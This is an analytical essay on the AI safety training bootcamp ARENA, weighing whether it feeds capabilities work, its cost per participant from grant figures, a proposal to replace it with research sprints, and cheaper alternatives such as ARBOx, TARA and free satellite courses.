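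A member of the second cohort then joined the discussion and said there was a good chance they would work in capabilities the following year. They wanted to work in alignment and were applying to several labs, but money was so scarce that they had spent several months with partial funding or none. If that continued, they would need a job, and they preferred capabilities to quantitative trading or work outside machine learning. They did not blame ARENA. They thought any programme that produced competent technical researchers would give those researchers the skills for capabilities work, and that McDougall had taken reasonable steps.

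This is one person describing a possibility, so it doesn't refute the prediction, but it does show a weakness in the defence. ARENA can select for commitment to alignment, but this participant was committed and still expected to leave because nobody was paying for the work. A grant or a job might have helped where better admissions would not.

When a participant joins a capabilities team, whether ARENA made things worse depends on what that person would otherwise have done. A trader who learns machine learning at ARENA and then joins such a team is a loss by the programme's own standards. Someone already heading for one might have gone there anyway, and ARENA could only have pulled them away. Jobs are also hard to sort into safety and capabilities by employer. O'Rourke and McDougall took the interest from OpenAI and Anthropic recruiters as a good sign, but both companies build frontier models,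 so a critic could see it as a cause for concern.

The worry also applies to the free exercises, which anyone can use. In 2023 O'Rourke and McDougall held back new material on adversarial attacks, evaluations and oversight, partly because teaching these subjects well in public might affect capabilities research. ARENA has since added evaluations to the course.

ARENA does not appear to have published any check of McDougall's prediction. The first two cohorts had around 21 people in total, so someone could probably find out in an afternoon where most of them work.

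## What the money buys, and whether it would do more elsewhere

A reader of the *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report* asked in the comments how much the fourth cohort had cost. Without that figure, they couldn't judge whether ARENA was better value than other training programmes. They also objected to ARENA's remark that the course lets people test their fit for alignment engineering "in a comparatively low-cost way". To them, five weeks in London with all expenses paid did not seem cheap next to an Apart Research hackathon, where people can try a small safety project over a weekend or so.

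ARENA replied that it was confident its course was among the most cost-effective of its kind, but gave no cost figures. It argued that everyone it selected could contribute to the field, that adding a participant cost relatively little because it paid no stipends, and that its outcomes were strong. It added that hackathons can give people some initial exposure, whereas ARENA gives them four weeks of comprehensive training.

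The reader was right about testing fit. Only two of the 33 participants became less sure that AI safety was for them, which ARENA called a low attrition rate. A course that admits people who are already committed will rarely change their minds, and a hackathon is a much cheaper first test. But a weekend hackathon can't teach someone reinforcement learning, and Open Philanthropy was paying for people to learn skills and use them.

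The point about stipends is weaker than it looks, because participants bear the cost that the funder avoids. A software engineer on $90,000 a year who takes five weeks of unpaid leave gives up about $8,700 before tax.

### The cost of a place

Another commenter found that Open Philanthropy had granted £245,895 (about $318,272) in July 2024, and asked whether it had paid for the fourth cohort. ARENA does not appear to have answered, but the timing fits, since the course began that September. If the grant paid only for that cohort, each of the 33 places cost about $9,600.

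The much larger 2025 grant probably paid for the next three cohorts, which had 84 participants in total. The table is based on the assumption that the grant covered all of their costs and nothing else.

| Cost of each | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Place, 4.0 | $318,272 ÷ 33 | About $9,600 |
| Place, 5.0 to 7.0 | $1,037,061 ÷ 84 | About $12,300 |
| Confirmed offer, 5.0 to 7.0 | $1,037,061 ÷ 12 | About $86,000 |
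| Hiring process that a participant credited to ARENA, 5.0 to 7.0 | $1,037,061 ÷ 3 | About $346,000 |
| Week of study saved, 5.0 to 7.0 | $1,037,061 ÷ 489 | About $2,100 |

The last row uses participants' guesses of how long the material would have taken them alone, minus the four weeks that ARENA spends teaching it:

28 × 5.3 + 27 × 6.8 + 29 × 5.4 ≈ 489 weeks

The cost per place depends a good deal on the assumptions. If the 2025 grant also covered the eighth cohort, each place cost about $9,400, and the apparent rise since 2024 disappears. If other funders contributed, the true cost was higher. Some of the rise could also be real, because ARENA has spent more on housing since the fourth cohort, when participants complained of maintenance problems and long journeys. The grant presumably also paid staff to write material that people outside London use, so part of it may not have funded places.

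Speed alone can't justify the grant, because each week saved costs $2,100. For the same money, a funder could pay people the equivalent of $110,000 a year to keep studying at home for those extra weeks. The case for ARENA has to depend on the people who would never have finished at home, and on the contacts and confidence that participants gain in London.

The two job figures don't give the price of adding a researcher to the field either. Most of the offers in the fifth cohort came before the course, so the $86,000 figure gives ARENA credit for jobs it didn't cause. The $346,000 figure leaves out everyone who found work later. It also treats a hiring process as a success, although some of the three candidates may have been rejected. The true price could be above or below either number. It depends on a share that nobody has published:

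cost per added researcher = cost per place ÷ share of participants who work in AI safety only because of ARENA

At $12,300 a place, each additional person in the field costs about $247,000 if one participant in 20 works there because of ARENA, $123,000 if one in ten does, and $49,000 if one in four does. Even $123,000 could be good value, since it is probably no more than a year's pay for a research engineer at a well-funded lab, and the person might stay in the field for a decade.

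### Whether research projects would teach more

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* calls ARENA "obviously valuable" but says the programme could use its weeks much better. Its author, a research manager at MATS who has taught or studied on several other safety programmes, thinks new researchers mostly lack practice in doing research, including designing experiments, setting up computing infrastructure and directing their own coding. ARENA's exercises are small and self-contained, with correct answers that automatic tests can check, so participants rarely have to decide what to do when nobody knows the answer.

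The proposal would replace the taught weeks with four one-week research sprints. The first three would cover interpretability, evaluations, and fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In the fourth, participants would choose a topic or contribute to open-source software. An optional week beforehand would teach practical skills such as estimating a project's computing needs, coding with AI tools, managing projects and handling conflict. Applicants would learn ARENA's existing material before they came, and a quiz would check that they had. Participants in programmes such as MATS could mentor for a week at a time, which would give them practice.

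The author first argued that this format would also be easier to expand, because it would need fewer teaching assistants. Hindmarch replied that teaching assistants were not ARENA's main obstacle to growth, and that inexperienced people doing open-ended research would probably need more help. The author then dropped easier expansion as a main reason for the format.

Hindmarch conceded that he expected four weeks of sprints to be more effective than the current course for people who had already learned ARENA's material. But he doubted there would be enough of them, because people generally struggle to get through the material alone. He also thought another research programme would add less to the field, which already has many of them and relatively few that teach skills.

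Another commenter calculated that someone spending one day a fortnight on the exercises would need most of a year to qualify. The author replied that people could get most of the value from a fraction of the material. As a participant, the author had finished only two of the five large sets of interpretability exercises by the end of that week, but later helped others with the rest after skimming their opening pages. The author may be more able than a typical applicant, who might not be able to skip as much.

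One former participant, who had since completed MATS, largely agreed with the proposal. They thought most of the really valuable content would fit into a week and that solving ARENA's exercises had not made them much better at research. They had gained more from the confidence, friendships and exposure to LISA. They also thought AI coding tools had made much of the detail in the exercises less important. Participants in the eighth cohort seem to have noticed the same change. The *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* lists working with AI coding agents among the topics they most often asked ARENA to add.

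The surveys partly support both sides. In each of the sixth, seventh and eighth cohorts, some participants wanted more time for their capstone projects. Participants in the eighth also liked that a hackathon gave them a second chance to do a research project. But when ARENA asked those three cohorts to name their favourite part of the curriculum, only 12 of 82 people chose the capstone, and most chose the taught weeks on interpretability or reinforcement learning. Enjoyment is a poor measure of usefulness, though, and participants might learn more from a frustrating week of research than from a pleasant week of exercises.

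Both sides accept that people should learn the basics and then do research, but they disagree about which of the two ARENA should pay to house people for. Sprints seem a better use of a place than learning the basics for someone who already has research experience, as eight members of the eighth cohort may have had, but a worse one for a software engineer who has never trained a transformer. The author suggested a cheap pilot, which would be more useful than further argument if the organisers checked on participants six months later and compared them with a similar group from ARENA.

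### ARBOx and the value of three more weeks

ARBOx compresses ARENA's course into two weeks in Oxford. The proposal argues that if two weeks really did help ARBOx's four alumni get into elite fellowships, ARENA needs to show what its other three weeks add. It recommends ARBOx over ARENA because ARBOx gives people much of the value in 40% of the time.

An ARBOx staff member replied that much of the course's value came from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction. These probably don't grow in proportion to a course's length, which could explain why a short course has a good record. The staff member also disputed that ARBOx works mainly as a credential. Participants gave an average of 9.15 out of 10 to the statement that it had helped them develop technical skills, and much lower scores to statements about its signalling value. These ratings are useful but limited evidence, because people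 may not know why a fellowship accepted them and may prefer to credit their skills. The staff member acknowledged that such ratings can mislead and said ARBOx was carrying out a six-month follow-up.

Of 19 respondents from the second ARBOx course, 14 were happy with its two-week length and five wanted a longer course. The staff member agreed that many participants probably got more than 40% of ARENA's value in 40% of the time, but thought most people with five weeks free would learn faster by spending all five at ARENA.

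For a participant with time to spare, that is a good argument. A funder has a different choice, because the beds that house one person for five weeks could house two and a half people for two weeks each. If each of them gets 40% of the benefit, the total is the same:

2.5 × 40% = 100%

Anything above 40% favours the shorter course, although extra travel and selection costs would reduce that advantage. The comparison also holds only if benefits add up across people. If employers only hire people who have reached a certain standard, partly training two and a half people may be worth less than training one person to that standard.

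Two weeks may also be too short for people new to machine learning. In *Deco's Quick takes*, Deco describes coming to ARBOx from ordinary software development and often being the weaker partner in pair programming, while others drew on postgraduate study or careers in the field. Deco studied ARENA's materials afterwards.

### A cheaper course on Saturdays

TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, teaches part of ARENA's curriculum on Saturdays so that participants can keep their jobs. Its first cohort met in Sydney and Melbourne for 14 weeks from March 2025. Participants worked in pairs with a remote teaching assistant, and in the taught weeks they studied for an average of almost three and a half more hours between Saturdays. They covered roughly one day of ARENA's material each week and spent the last three weeks on projects, which left no time for reinforcement learning.

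The whole cohort cost A$18,880, or about US$12,000, which is roughly what one place at ARENA costs. Divided among 21 participants, that is A$899 each (about US$575), and one more participant would have added only A$382. The cost was low partly because volunteers organised the course and other organisations provided rooms for free. Even if paid staff and rented rooms made the course five times as expensive, a place would cost less than a quarter of what one costs at ARENA.

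Nineteen of the 21 finished. One accepted an offer from a research programme, and three found part-time AI safety roles that TARA attributes directly to their projects. None of the four outcomes was a full-time job. The results are good for US$12,000, but the numbers are small, and TARA, like ARENA, has trouble showing what would have happened without the programme.

TARA also asked a question that ARENA should copy. Its participants put their chance of completing ARENA's curriculum alone at 41.8% on average. Taken literally, that means about 11 of the 19 finished because of the course:

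19 × (1 − 0.418) ≈ 11

The cost per additional finisher would then be about A$1,700. This estimate is probably too low, because TARA taught only part of the curriculum and people who have just finished a course may underrate their willpower. Still, it measures the benefit participants at both programmes describe, which is getting through material they might otherwise have abandoned.

ARENA is far more selective than TARA, which accepted 21 of its 46 applicants without a coding test or interview. TARA's organisers admitted that they had given participants too little help with next steps and too few links to the wider field, which is where LISA is strongest. They see the course as preparation for programmes such as MATS, and as an option for people who can't spend a month abroad. TARA looks like much better value than ARENA if a funder wants more people with basic skills, but it probably isn't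 a substitute if the funder wants a few very able people to meet their future employers.

### The free materials

TARA and ARBOx both depend on a curriculum that ARENA wrote, and the cost per place doesn't count the people who learn from it outside London. The latest example is AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals*, a free course that began on 21 November 2026 and runs for 14 Saturdays. Up to 12 people attend each session, where an instructor helps them work through the parts of ARENA's materials that suit their goals. The organisers use TARA's curriculum as a guide and say the course is not an ARENA programme. Like TARA, they take a refundable deposit to discourage dropouts.

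After the sixth cohort, ARENA decided to put more effort into supporting people studying alone and courses run by others, which it calls "satellites". It had mostly fixed the problems with the London programme and thought its limited resources would do more for these learners than "chasing marginal gains" in person. It planned new content for a wider audience and a better website, and invited people to run a version in the San Francisco Bay Area. It still planned to maintain the bootcamp and improve it where possible.

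That decision matters for where the next grant should go, because ARENA was effectively saying that extra effort would achieve more outside its in-person courses. It has since acted on part of the plan. The *ARENA 7.0 Impact Report* describes a new website that brings the materials together, the largest expansion of the curriculum so far, and hopes of hiring a full-time content developer in 2026. But a few months later, ARENA cited the structure and motivation its in-person courses provide as a major reason to "scale up in the near future". It did not explain how it would divide money between the courses and the materials.

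Free materials alone don't replace a course. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* says that people working by themselves should expect to struggle more often and for longer, because they have no partner or teaching assistant to ask. The interpretability week alone contains about nine days of content. People also use the materials very differently. *ARENA learning experience* records 42.7 hours of work, about one working week, and an exercise skipped because it seemed too advanced to be necessary. A local course such as Montréal's is a promising compromise, since it adds a timetable, an instructor and other learners without the cost of flights and a month's accommodation.

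The size of this benefit is unknown. ARENA's reports on the sixth, seventh and eighth cohorts give no figures for visitors, active users, people who finish the exercises or outside courses that use them. The closest public figure is the 300 members of its study group in 2023, but people can join a chat group without doing the exercises. ARENA plans to add user accounts and progress trackers to the new website, which would let it count how many people get beyond the first chapter.

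Even a modest number of people learning through satellites could change the value of the grants. If 100 people a year learned as much from a satellite as TARA's participants did, they would outnumber the people ARENA teaches in London, and each would cost ARENA almost nothing once it had written the exercises. But a funder couldn't simply close the bootcamp and keep this benefit, because the London cohorts help ARENA improve the materials. When ARENA first taught evaluations, participants found bugs in the code and found that some exercises needed reordering, and ARENA later rebuilt some of that material. Satellites could do some of this testing, but ARENA would still need staff to fix the problems they found.
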